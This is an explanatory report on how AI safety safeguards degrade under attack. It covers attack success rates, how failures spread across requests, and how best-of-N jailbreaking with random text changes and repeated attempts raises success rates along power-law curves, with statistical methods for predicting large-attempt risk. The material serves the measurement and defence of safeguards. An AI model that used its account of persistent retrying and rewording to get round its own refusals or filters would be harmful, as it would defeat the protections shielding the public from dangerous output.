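# Whether AI safeguards fail gradually or suddenly

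## What does it mean for an AI safeguard to fail gradually or suddenly?

An AI safeguard is a measure meant to stop an AI model from producing harmful output or taking harmful action. Developers build some safeguards into the model during training and place others around it to work while people use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes both groups and concludes that all of these safeguards are useful but none is reliable against a determined attacker. Four kinds of safeguard are relevant here.

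Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Developers mostly do this by asking people to rate the model's answers, then training the model towards the answers they rate well. Refusal training has worked if, for example, a chatbot declines to tell someone how to poison a neighbour's dog. A filter is a separate classifier that scores each input or output and blocks whatever scores above a threshold, much as a spam filter does with email. The user sees a notice instead of an answer.

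A prompt defence is text or formatting that an operator adds to the model's input to make it resist bad requests. For example, a shop might instruct its customer-service assistant to answer customers' emails but never follow orders in them. A monitor checks conversations, actions or the model's internal states and flags suspicious ones for a response. The conversation may continue, but if someone spends a week asking about growing pathogens, the monitor refers their account to a reviewer, who can close it.

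### Attacks, judges and the attack success rate

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Prompt injection is a related attack in which someone hides hostile instructions in material that the model reads while doing a task. For example, an assistant sorting a user's inbox might open an email containing an instruction to forward every message to a stranger.

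Researchers usually sum up how well a safeguard holds with one number, the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeds. Each request gets one attempt unless the researchers state otherwise. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent 264 harmful requests to eight models whose weights anyone can download, first plainly and then wrapped in known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, and the second figure is the ASR.

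A judge, which can be a person, a simple program or another language model, decides which answers count as unsafe. Different judges can give very different results. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored an attack that uses rarely spoken languages. They measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 96.0% with a program that only looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% with a language model that also rated how specific and convincing the answers were. When they read the final answers from one of the three target models, they found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English.

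Better judges also make mistakes. When Maple and colleagues checked their judge against human labels, it missed 16.4% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The second rate can't hold across their whole benchmark, because the judge would then flag at least 37.9% of any model's answers as unsafe, and they report 18.65%. The labelled responses were presumably harder to judge than typical ones. Either way, the benchmark's percentages are better for comparing conditions than for estimating the absolute risk.

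### Three questions inside one phrase

Researchers usually use attack success rate (ASR) to compare safeguards. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives a typical comparison: one class of attack succeeded 74% of the time against a model with no added safeguard, 75% with a prompt defence that primes the model to refuse, and 3% with a filter. The prompt defence had no measurable effect, while the filter greatly reduced the success rate. With 300 attempts per safeguard, 3% is about nine successes.

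Does that filter fail gracefully? The phrase runs three questions together:

1. Across requests: do the failures fall evenly on all requests, or do they pile up on a few?
2. Along a stress axis: as pressure on the safeguard grows, does protection fade or does it drop?
3. In severity: when the safeguard fails, is the output slightly bad or fully harmful?

Take the spread across requests first. Every request has its own per-request success probability, the chance that one attempt on that request gets through. The expected ASR is the plain average of these:

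ASR = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

A filter with an average failure rate of 3% could fail 3% of the time on every request, or it could always work on 97 requests in a hundred and always fail on the other three. Trends are ambiguous in the same way. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) listed falling success rates for prompt injection among that year's improvements in training. Every injection may have become slightly less likely to work, or most may have stopped working while a few worked as well as before.

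To measure how a safeguard fails under pressure, a tester needs a stress axis, which is a quantity they can raise step by step to increase that pressure. Examples are the number of attempts, the length of a conversation, and the amount of change to a model's weights. The safeguard's degradation profile is the curve of its failure rate, or of the severity of its failures, plotted against that quantity. A cliff is a part of the curve where a small increase in stress causes a large loss of protection.

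Attempts give an easy example of a slow slope. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, an attack with a 1% chance per try has about a 60% chance of at least one success in 90 independent tries, though no single try is any better than the first. They also ran a version of this. Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, gave no harmful answer to any of 50 plainly worded requests when it answered each of them once. When the researchers collected 100 answers to each, with the wording unchanged, the stricter judge counted a success on half of the requests. (Some of the hundred answers were incoherent or off the subject, so "success" deserves some suspicion here.)

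Failures could be spread across requests in different ways and still produce that result. If every request had the same 0.7% chance of failure per attempt, about half of them would fail at least once in 100 attempts. The same would be true if half of the requests had a chance of several per cent per attempt and the other half had none. Telling the two cases apart requires counting the failures for each request.

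Severity is how much harm a failed response could do, not how often failures occur. A model often neither refuses nor fully complies. Maple and colleagues give each response two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for whether it helps someone commit it. On the second scale, 1 means background information that anyone could look up, and 2 means specific, usable help. An answer can condemn an act in its first line and explain how to do it in the next. Tests of AI agents need a similar distinction, because an injected instruction may distract an agent from the user's task without the attacker getting what they wanted.

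### Gradual in one sense, sudden in another

The answers to these questions are logically independent. For example, an operator might run a filter on its own servers and let requests through unchecked whenever those servers overload. The stress axis here is traffic. The filter checks every request until traffic exceeds capacity and then checks none, so the failure is sudden along the axis and even across requests. It may still be mild, because the model behind the filter has been trained to refuse harmful requests and still declines most of those that reach it.

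A model might reliably refuse harmful requests on nearly every subject but have a blind spot for one kind of fraud, where each attempt has a 2% chance of producing a complete, workable plan. The chance that at least one attempt has succeeded rises gradually as attempts accumulate, so someone who looked only at that curve would call the failure graceful. They would miss that the failures are almost all on one subject and that each one produces a complete plan.

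An average over many requests can hide sudden failures. Suppose a tester holds conversations of up to 100 turns about 100 harmful requests, and each request has an exact breaking point. The model refuses until that turn and complies from then on. The failure rate at turn *t* is the share of requests that have reached their breaking point by that turn.

- If the breaking points spread evenly over the 100 turns, the profile is gradual. The failure rate is 10% at turn 10, 20% at turn 20, and so on up a straight line.
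- If most of the breaking points bunch between turns 40 and 60, the profile is S-shaped. The failure rate stays near zero for a long time, climbs steeply through the middle and flattens out near 100%.
- If all of them fall at turn 50, the profile is a step: nothing at turn 49, everything at turn 50.

In all three cases, the safeguard fails abruptly on each request, and the shape of the average curve depends on how much the breaking points differ between requests. A smooth average curve is therefore poor evidence that the safeguard weakens gradually on any particular request, and it can still fail suddenly on the one someone cares about, such as a request for a nerve agent recipe.

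Whether an S-shaped profile contains a cliff depends on what counts as a small increase in stress. Twenty extra turns of conversation may be a small increase for a script, which can run them in a few seconds, but a large one for a person, who may need an afternoon.

### Where the terms come from

The term "graceful degradation" comes from fault-tolerant computing. Engineers had two broad ways to design a computer that could survive broken parts. They could keep spare units idle and swap one in when a working unit failed, or they could keep every unit working and spread the load over the remaining units after a failure. The second design degrades gracefully because the machine slows down but keeps running. Even in the early literature, though, a "gracefully degrading" system could still crash outright. *A Reliability Model for Gracefully Degrading and Standby-Sparing Systems* (Borgerson and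 Freitas, 1975) presents an early model of how reliable such machines are, based on four causes of crashes, including running out of resources and a solitary fault.

Engineers also had to give up a convenient measure because of this idea. An early definition of dependability was the probability that a system will work when someone needs it. Parhami, in *From Defects to Failures*, objects that this makes sense only for systems that are either "completely operational or totally failed". It can't describe a machine running at 60%. Almost the same objection applies to the ASR, which also classes every outcome as a success or a failure and gives the share of successes.

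Engineers have measured graceful degradation by how much of a system still works after parts of it fail. *A measure of graceful degradation in parallel-computer systems* counts the working paths that remain between processors and memory as faults occur. *Using Architectural Properties to Model and Measure System-Wide Graceful Degradation* treats graceful degradation as a property of the whole system, measured by how useful the system remains when different combinations of components fail. The analogy with AI safeguards is limited because processors mostly break at random, whereas attackers choose what to attack.

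The term for sudden failure, "cliff edge effect", comes from nuclear safety. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* defines it as severely abnormal conditions that result from "an abrupt transition from one status of a facility to another" after a small change in a parameter or an input. For example, a sea wall keeps out water that stays one centimetre below its top, but water that rises above the top can reach the pumps and generators that cool the reactor. The IAEA's *Evaluation of Design Robustness of Nuclear Installations Against External Hazards* (2024) lists lessons from the Fukushima Daiichi accident, including the need for margins wide enough to avoid cliff edge effects and margins against natural hazards worse than the designers had planned for.

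### Why the shape matters for a decision

A developer who knows that a safeguard fails gradually can plan to respond as failures increase. If the share of successful attacks climbs from 1% to 2% to 4% over some weeks, the developer has time to retrain a filter, suspend accounts or withdraw a feature. But a gradual rise gives no warning if nobody detects the successful attacks.

When a safeguard has a step-like profile, its failure rate stays flat until it collapses, so monitoring that rate gives no warning. The developer can instead keep the model well short of the point of collapse. If a safeguard collapses at around 50 turns of conversation, for example, the developer can end conversations at 20. Nuclear engineers call that distance a margin, and setting one requires knowing roughly where the collapse happens. That is harder for an AI model than for a sea wall, because the developer has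 to find the point of collapse along every dimension that an attacker might think of.

A low failure rate in ordinary use does not show how much stress a safeguard can withstand. When Maple and colleagues sent plain requests about violent crime, 1.56% of the answers were unsafe, the lowest rate of any category. Under attack, the rate rose to 16.67%, the largest increase of any category. The rate for hate speech rose only from 17.71% to 21.79%. The baseline for violent crime is imprecise because it rests on three unsafe answers out of 192, but the two categories clearly started at different rates and ended up close together. Because the comparison has only two levels of stress, attack and no attack, it cannot show whether the safeguards failed gradually or suddenly.

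Sudden failure can still be preferable to gradual failure in some cases. Consider a safeguard that fails 5% of the time from the first attempt and never gets worse, so it has no point of sudden collapse. A developer might accept that for insults or pirated song lyrics and monitor the failure rate. But for help with a biological weapon, even one complete answer may be too many, and the early warning would come at the same time as the harm. A safeguard that holds up against much more pressure before failing suddenly would be safer there.

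## Does an average attack success rate hide requests that always fail and requests that never do?

An attack success rate (ASR) of 10% could mean that every request succeeds one time in ten, or that one request in ten always succeeds and the rest never do. In the first case, the safeguard is slightly weak against every request, and anyone who gets a refusal can ask again until the request succeeds. In the second case, repeating a refused request doesn't help, and the developer has a short list of requests to block.

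One attempt per request can't separate the two cases, however many requests the tester adds. If the requests are a random sample from a larger pool, each attempt succeeds with a probability equal to the pool's average, and the spread around that average leaves no trace in the count. A second attempt at every request does leave a trace. If every request has a 10% chance, both attempts succeed on about 1% of requests. If a tenth of the requests always succeed, both attempts succeed on 10%. Writing *p* for the per-request success probability, the general rule for independent attempts is:

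variance of p = (share of requests that succeed on both attempts) − ASR²

More attempts per request show how success rates are distributed across requests, as well as how much they vary. If every request had the same 10% chance of success and was tried ten times, about 35% of requests would have no successes, 39% would have one, 19% would have two, and almost none would have more than five. If instead 10% of requests always succeeded and the rest never did, 90% would have no successes and 10% would have ten.

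The usual scoring counts a prompt that works once in ten tries the same as one that works every time, as Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) point out in *The Great Pretender*. They also had the judge score each jailbreak ten times and counted it only if all ten verdicts were "harmful". The measured ASR fell by 12 to 24 percentage points, but the fall disappeared once they removed the randomness from the judge's verdicts. A prompt that seems to work seven times in ten may therefore just be a borderline case that the judge scores inconsistently.

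### Testing for two peaks

If the distribution of success rates were bimodal, meaning it had two peaks, one peak would be requests that almost never succeed and the other would be requests that almost always do. The simplest way to check is to attempt each request many times and plot a histogram of the success rates.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, drew such histograms for two Llama 2 models. They used 100 harmful requests and collected 49 answers to each request under each of 49 settings. The settings differed partly in temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. The ASR for a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the histogram changed. As the temperature rose, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance of success to a small one.

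A histogram of success rates by request is least reliable near zero. A request with a true success rate of 1% will fail 20 times in a row about 82% of the time, and 20 straight failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 14%. The bar at zero therefore mixes requests that never succeed with requests that rarely do. Broadwater (2026) reports in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* that the estimated failure rate for most prompts settled only after 20 to 50 answers.

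Another approach is to fit a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β, and its density is proportional to

p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

with a mean of α / (α + β). The parameters determine the shape:

- If both are below 1, the curve is a U with peaks at 0 and 1, which is the bimodal case.
- If only α is below 1, there is a single peak at 0 with a tail to the right.
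- If only β is below 1, there is a single peak at 1 with a tail to the left.
- If both are above 1, there is a single hump somewhere in between.

For example, α = 0.1 with β = 0.9 and α = 10 with β = 90 both give an average of 10%. The first distribution is U-shaped. In the second, nearly every request has a rate between 4% and 16%.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fits this curve to an unusually large dataset, with 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests, for 12 combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges. The method fits the counts of successes rather than the observed rates, which accounts for chance when the number of attempts is limited. Only two of the 12 fits had both parameters below 1. Eight had a single peak at zero with a tail, and two were weighted towards 1.

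Both U-shaped fits came from the same attack on GPT-4.1-mini, and the other two attacks on that model gave a single peak. So calling a model's safeguards bimodal makes little sense without naming the attack and the set of requests. Feng and colleagues also checked the fits against the data and found that three of the 12 did poorly. They suggest the cause may be too many requests with success rates of exactly 0 or 1, in which case the Beta curve is missing some real second peaks.

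A mixture model can reveal clusters that a single Beta curve can't represent, such as one at a 0% success rate and another at 60%. It assumes that the requests come from two or more groups, each with its own typical success rate, and estimates the size and rate of each group. The tester fits the model with one group, then with two, and accepts the second group only if the fit improves by more than the extra parameters alone would explain.

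Hartigan's dip test doesn't assume that the data follow a distribution of any particular shape. It measures the largest gap between the observed cumulative distribution and the closest distribution with a single peak. If the gap is larger than chance would produce, there is probably more than one peak. The test has two limitations with safeguard data. Success rates from 20 attempts can take only 21 values, and the resulting ties can look like extra peaks. A cluster of two or three requests in a hundred at the far end may also be too small for the test to detect.

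The scale of the plot matters too. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that per-request success rates follow a log-normal distribution, which is a single bell curve when plotted on a logarithmic scale. The evidence comes from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, attacked with randomly disturbed versions of harmful requests. For Qwen2.5-7B, the fitted values imply a median success rate of about 1.2%, with two-thirds of requests between 0.2% and 7%. For the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, two-thirds lie between 2.7% and 8%. (Biroli tuned the disturbance separately for each model, so the widths mean more than the medians.)

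On an ordinary scale, the success rates of requests to the 7B model would cluster at zero with a long tail of higher values, but on a logarithmic scale the requests form one group of varying difficulty, with no separate class that never succeeds. The absence of that class is as much an assumption as a finding, because Biroli's statistical model treats a request with no successes as one that hasn't succeeded yet.

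### Twenty answers to each of 876 requests

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), first published in December 2025 and revised in October 2026, measured how often a model switches between refusing and complying when given the same harmful request. It covers four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and 876 requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Larsen sent each request without any jailbreak at four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), with five random seeds at each. That makes 20 answers per request from each model and 70,080 in total. A language model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

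To summarise the labels, Larsen defines a Safety Stability Index (SSI) for each request:

SSI = (number of answers with the most common label) / (number of answers)

A request that gets 17 refusals, two partial answers and one full answer scores 17/20, or 0.85. Complete agreement scores 1, and an even three-way split scores about a third. Larsen calls a request unstable if it scores below 0.8, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 answers agree. The index measures consistency rather than safety, so a request for bomb-making instructions would also score 1 if the model fully answered it all 20 times.

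| Model | Requests whose label changed | Unstable requests | Mean SSI | Answers that were refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 6.7% | 0.965 | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 10.4% | 0.944 | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 12.0% | 0.938 | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 11.8% | 0.938 | 92.5% |

Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests changed label at least once. A higher refusal rate did not mean more consistent labels: Qwen 3 refused most often but had the largest share of requests that changed label, while Gemma refused least often and had the smallest. Gemma also consistently failed to refuse some requests. 81.6% of its requests never changed label, but only 78.5% of its answers were refusals, so at least 27 requests must have drawn partial compliance every time or full compliance every time.

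On average, 24.9% of requests changed label, but more than half of these only moved between refusal and partial compliance (a hedged answer). Counting partial compliance as refusal lowers the average to 11.4%.

Larsen reports no formal test for bimodality, but the published totals allow a rough histogram. Four models and 876 requests make 3,504 pairs. At least one of the 20 answers complied fully in 454 pairs (13%), and none did in the other 87%. In 11.4% of pairs, some answers complied fully and others didn't. If both figures rest on the same labels, as they appear to, all 20 answers complied fully in between 1% and 2% of pairs. Among the 454 pairs, the median expected number of attempts an attacker would need was two, which corresponds to a success rate of about half.

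The distribution has one tall peak at firm refusal, a long tail across the whole range, and at most a small bump at the far end. Too many requests fall in the middle for it to be cleanly bimodal, but it is even less like the pattern expected from a safeguard that fails a little on every request.

Requests for copyrighted material make up much of the tail. Larsen sorted the requests into categories by keyword and found 112 that asked for such material, such as a passage from a book. Of these, 89.3% were unstable, with a mean SSI of 0.568, and the model complied fully 45.9% of the time. None of the 15 self-harm requests was unstable. Larsen attributes this to models responding inconsistently when it is unclear whether a request is harmful at all. That seems right, and it makes the tail's length less alarming.

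The category figures need some caution because copyright, hacking and misinformation alone would make about 132 unstable requests, more than Larsen's overall count for Llama under either judge. Either the categories overlap or the figures come from different sets of labels. Copyright requests also can't fully explain tails of this kind, because Feng and colleagues excluded them and still found a peak at zero with a tail in most of their fits.

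The numbers depend on the judge. The table uses labels from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also used a larger Llama model as a judge, and by its labels 68% of requests never changed label, 17.7% changed occasionally and 14.3% were unstable. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of the answers they both labelled. When Larsen kept only the answers they agreed on, the share of requests that changed label fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Judge error presumably explains some of the drop, but the filter also removes answers that really are borderline.

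Pooling the temperatures also adds to the spread. With Claude as judge, 5.1% of Llama's requests changed label between seeds at temperature 0, and 23.6% did at temperature 1. Tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change an answer even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next word and so should in principle repeat itself. Once one word changes, the rest of the answer diverges. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical texts for only 17.6% of requests. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes the same effect, with between 1.0% and 4.3% of verdicts flipping from run to run. The flips in each direction almost cancelled out, so the average barely moved.

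In Larsen's best-known result, one answer picked at random from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label of all 20 answers 92.5% of the time. Agreement rose to 95.1% with three answers and 97.8% with ten. When the temperature was fixed and the comparison was with the majority label across the five seeds, a single answer matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

The 92.5% is the same as the mean SSI, because the index measures the chance that a random answer carries the most common label. It is useful for labeling benchmark requests correctly but less useful for judging danger, since a request that gets 14 refusals and six complete answers has a majority label of "refusal".

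### A request or a wording?

Larsen used one wording per request, so a request that never succeeded might succeed if worded differently. In *Distillability of LLM Security Logic*, Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2025) measured a separate success rate for each exact prompt. They turned each of 80 harmful questions into 75 jailbreak prompts and sent every prompt 20 times to each of three models. For most questions, the success rates clustered around 0 and 1, with a considerable share in between. This distribution is closer to two peaks than Larsen's, and it came from jailbreaks rather than plain requests.

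Nearly every question had at least one prompt that worked, yet between 13% and 37% of the prompts, depending on the model and the source of the questions, failed all 20 times. Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model to predict which of two prompts for the same question had the higher success rate. It was right 69% to 79% of the time on questions it hadn't seen, compared with 50% by chance, so the differences between prompts aren't just noise. The measured success rates are probably too high, though, because the researchers asked the judge about each long answer three times and counted the attack as a success if it answered "unsafe" even once.

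Slightly rewording a prompt can be enough to get it past a model's safeguards. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o each refused more than 94% of slightly reworded prompts, but about a third of the original prompts had at least one rewording that got through. Failure rates depended heavily on what the prompt asked for. More than 20% of the rewordings got through for some kinds of text, notably ransomware notes, while none of the requests for working malware did.

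*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) uses a statistical model of jailbreak success that accounts for the target model, the attack strategy and the subject. It finds a log-odds variance of 3.67 between prompts, compared with 0.43 between the study's participants. With that variance, if a typical prompt succeeds 10% of the time, a prompt one standard deviation easier succeeds about 43% of the time, and one that much harder succeeds about 1.6% of the time. The method assumes that prompt difficulty has a single bell-shaped spread, so it couldn't have detected two peaks.

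### Larger models

Broadwater tested GPT-4o and three open models on about 225 prompts, first with three answers per prompt at temperature 0. The worst model failed on 31.9% of its answers. If every prompt had carried that same risk, about 32% of prompts would have had no failures in three answers. If each prompt either always failed or never did, 68% would have had none. The actual figure was roughly two-thirds. This is only weak evidence for all-or-nothing failure, because a model at temperature 0 mostly repeats itself, so the second and third answers add little information.

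There is less evidence for 2026 frontier models. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (Polyakov and Kuznetsov, 2026) reports an attack that succeeded in 1.7% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 4.2% against GPT-5.1, but that succeeded at least once on three of the five requests tried against each model. In a separate test on GPT-5.4, the strongest version of the attack was tried ten times on each of 20 other requests, and 24% of those attempts succeeded. The attack never succeeded on eight of the 20 requests, always succeeded on one, and succeeded between 10% and 80% of the time on the other 11.

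Polyakov and Kuznetsov call this distribution bimodal, but more than half of the requests lie in the middle, so it looks more like Larsen's tall peak with a fatter tail. The requests weren't all equally risky. If every attempt had a 24% chance of success, only one or two of the 20 requests would be expected to fail all ten times, but eight did. Much of the difference was between subjects. The attack succeeded in 75% of attempts at harassment requests and about 2% of attempts at requests about violence. Even so, ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 28%, so some of the eight might well have succeeded with more attempts.

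## How does the failure rate grow when an attacker keeps trying?

An attacker who gets a refusal can cheaply ask again. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) estimated that a run of up to 100 attempts per request against GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, cost $9. The run got harmful answers to half of the requests.

ASR@N is the share of harmful requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds, so ASR@1 is the ordinary attack success rate (ASR). Two safeguards with the same ASR can have very different ASR@100. If the attempts are independent, the difference comes entirely from how success rates vary between requests.

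### From one request to many

Take a single request with a per-request success probability of *p*. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Two independent attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)², and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The attacker succeeds unless every attempt fails, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

When the chance of success per attempt, p, is small, the chance of at least one success is about 63% after 1/p attempts and about 95% after 3/p. A request with a one in 10,000 chance per attempt therefore has a curve of the same shape as one with a 1% chance, but it takes a hundred times as many attempts to reach the same overall chance of success.

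For a set of requests, ASR@N is the average of that expression over the set:

ASR@N = 1 − average of (1 − p)^N

The order of the steps matters. A tester who averages first and puts the ASR into the formula for a single request gets 1 − (1 − ASR)^N, which is correct only if every request has the same p. Otherwise the result is too high, because retries add little at either end of the range. A request that nearly always succeeds has almost nothing left to gain, and one that almost never succeeds gains very slowly. In the extreme case, where each request either always succeeds or never does, retries add nothing at all. For any set of requests, then,

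ASR ≤ ASR@N ≤ 1 − (1 − ASR)^N

With an attack success rate (ASR) of 10%, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is between 10% and 99.997%. The ASR alone therefore gives almost no information about what a persistent attacker can achieve.

All of this assumes an attacker who keeps trying but doesn't learn from refusals. One who studies each refusal and adjusts the next attempt raises p and succeeds sooner. A developer can keep N small by closing an account after its tenth harmful request, at least until the attacker opens another. The attempts also have to differ. Hughes and colleagues sent unchanged requests 500 times each at temperature 0, where a model mostly repeats its answer, and the success rate barely rose.

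### Four safeguards with the same attack success rate

The table shows four imaginary safeguards, each with an ASR of 10%. In two of them, the success rates follow a Beta distribution.

| Success rates across requests | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | Attempts needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request at 10% | 10% | 65% | nearly 100% | 7 |
| One peak at zero and a long tail, Beta(0.2, 1.8) | 10% | 34% | 57% | 45 |
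| Two peaks, Beta(0.05, 0.45) | 10% | 20% | 28% | about 129,000 |
| One request in ten always succeeds, the rest never do | 10% | 10% | 10% | never reached |

These safeguards would score the same on a benchmark that tried each request once. After 100 attempts, the first has failed on nearly every request, while the failure rate of the last has not risen.

The Beta distributions fall in between because many of their requests are very hard. About 29% of requests have a success probability below one in a thousand under Beta(0.2, 1.8), and about 65% do under Beta(0.05, 0.45). A hundred attempts rarely succeed on these requests, so most of the gain from repeated attempts comes from requests in the middle of the range. The two-peaked distribution, Beta(0.05, 0.45), has few requests in that range.

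Retrying therefore gains an attacker less when a safeguard's failures are concentrated in certain requests, and most when the safeguard has a small chance of failing on every request. This weakens the case for calling evenly spread failure graceful. Such a safeguard has no obvious hole for a tester to find, but an attacker can get any request through it with a short script that keeps retrying.

Biroli reaches a similar conclusion from a different statistical model. When requests vary more in difficulty around the same typical level, an AI model is weaker against a few attempts, because some easy requests fail almost immediately, but stronger against a very large number of attempts.

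The protection also depends on what the attacker wants. Feng and colleagues consider an attacker who draws a new harmful request at random for each attempt and is satisfied with any success. Each attempt succeeds with probability equal to the ASR, so the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − ASR)^N, however the failures are distributed. Such an attacker would have a 65% chance of succeeding within ten attempts against any of the four safeguards in the table. Concentrating failures in fewer requests helps against someone who needs an answer to one particular question, but not against someone who would be satisfied with an embarrassing screenshot of any harmful answer.

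### Up to 10,000 attempts per request

The best-known data on repeated attempts are two years old and cover models that are long out of date. Hughes and colleagues tried each of 159 HarmBench requests up to 10,000 times on several leading models of 2024, making small random changes to the text each time. They checked every apparent success by hand and counted partial but relevant help as a success.

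Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to one of 159 requests (0.6%) when asked each one once in plain words. With random changes to the requests, it gave a harmful answer to 41% of them within 100 attempts each and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89% within 10,000 attempts, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 0% for a single plain request to 50%.

On the Claude and GPT models, between 53% and 71% of the requests that eventually succeeded did so within 100 attempts, compared with only 22% to 30% on the Gemini models. A test that stopped at 100 attempts would have found most of these requests on the Claude and GPT models but missed most of them on the Gemini models.

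Both persistence and the changes to the text contributed to the rise from 0.6% to 78%. On three leading models, the success rate after 500 attempts was between 3.5 and 22 times as high with the changes as without them. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful text again, it produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time, so most successes were lucky.

The more lasting result was the shape of the curve. Hughes and colleagues plotted −log(ASR@N) against N with both axes on a logarithmic scale, and for most models the points lay close to a straight line. A straight line on such a plot is a power law:

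−log(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b)

When ASR@N is high, −log(ASR@N) nearly equals the share of requests on which no attempt has succeeded. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in attempts then divides that share by the same factor. The slope *b* was similar for many of the models, while *a* varied a lot.

The line fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate of text attacks at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. But GPT-4o's unbroken share shrank slightly faster than a power law, and the forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates.

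An artefact of the experiment made the curves for two other models, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, level off at large N, as if persistence had a limit. Attempts at each request stopped at the first apparent success. If a person later rejected that success, the request was counted as one the model had resisted, even though the remaining attempts were never made.

### Where the power law comes from

The power law is odd because no single request follows one. By the formula for a single request, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially. At p = 1%, each further 100 attempts multiplies that chance by about 0.37. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this exponential fall when they analysed each request in Hughes and colleagues' data separately. They found the same contrast between individual problems and the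 average when small language models repeatedly attempted mathematics problems.

The requests with the smallest success probabilities explain the contrast. If p is a request's success probability per attempt, then after N attempts the attacker has very probably succeeded on any request whose p is well above 1/N and failed on any whose p is well below it, so the unbroken share is roughly the share of requests with p below 1/N.

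Suppose the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). Integrating it from 0 to 1/N gives a share proportional to N^(−b), which is a power law. Each request's chance of failing all N attempts still falls exponentially with N, but at any N there are harder requests that have probably not succeeded yet.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, for large N, −log(ASR@N) follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of p near zero is a power law with exponent b − 1. The "only if" half requires some mild technical conditions. The shape of the distribution elsewhere, including any second peak near 1, does not affect the exponent.

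For a Beta distribution, b equals α. With Beta(0.2, 1.8), each tenfold increase in attempts eventually leaves 63% of the unbroken requests unbroken, so the unbroken share falls from 43% at 100 attempts to 27% at 1,000 and 17% at 10,000. With Beta(0.05, 0.45), 89% remain unbroken after each tenfold increase, which is why the attacker needs a very large number of attempts to reach 50%.

Schaeffer and colleagues fitted distributions to the success rates behind these curves, and most had an upper limit far below 1, such as 0.01 or 0.1. On those models, the random text changes made hardly any request easy. Many requests had success rates close to zero, and there was no second peak at the high end.

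Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, was the exception. Its ASR@N rose faster than any power law, which Schaeffer and colleagues attribute to the lack of requests with a success probability near zero. The attack succeeded on all 159 requests within the allowed number of attempts, so even the hardest request had a success probability well above zero. Without ever harder requests to slow the decline, the average chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially, as it does for each individual request.

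The explanation is mathematically sound, but the claim that every request succeeded is less certain. Hughes and colleagues report that 94% of requests succeeded against what appears to be the same model, after rejecting false successes by hand. Schaeffer and colleagues presumably used the automatic labels. Even if all 159 requests did succeed, a larger set might contain harder ones.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest two reasons why success rates cluster near zero in this way. People who build benchmarks aim for a spread of difficulty, and researchers are more likely to take an interest in a pattern as neat as a power law. If the first is right, the exponent depends on the choice of requests as well as the model. Comparing two models' exponents then makes sense only if testers used the same requests, attack and judge.

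### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

The link between the distribution and the curve gives testers a way to predict a large number of attempts from a small one. Feng and colleagues call their method SABER, and it is the source of the 12 Beta fits to GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Averaging (1 − p)^N over a Beta distribution gives an exact expression for the unbroken share:

1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β+N) / Γ(α+β+N)]

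Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. As N grows, the second bracket approaches N^(−α), which leaves a simpler formula:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

The parameter α sets the speed. The larger it is, the faster retries pay off. (Feng and colleagues at one point describe a small α as a sign of rapid growth, but their own formula gives the opposite.)

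The version of SABER that did best in most tests takes only the slope from the fitted distribution and starts from a measured success rate. If *n* is the number of attempts that the tester has made at each request, the prediction is

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

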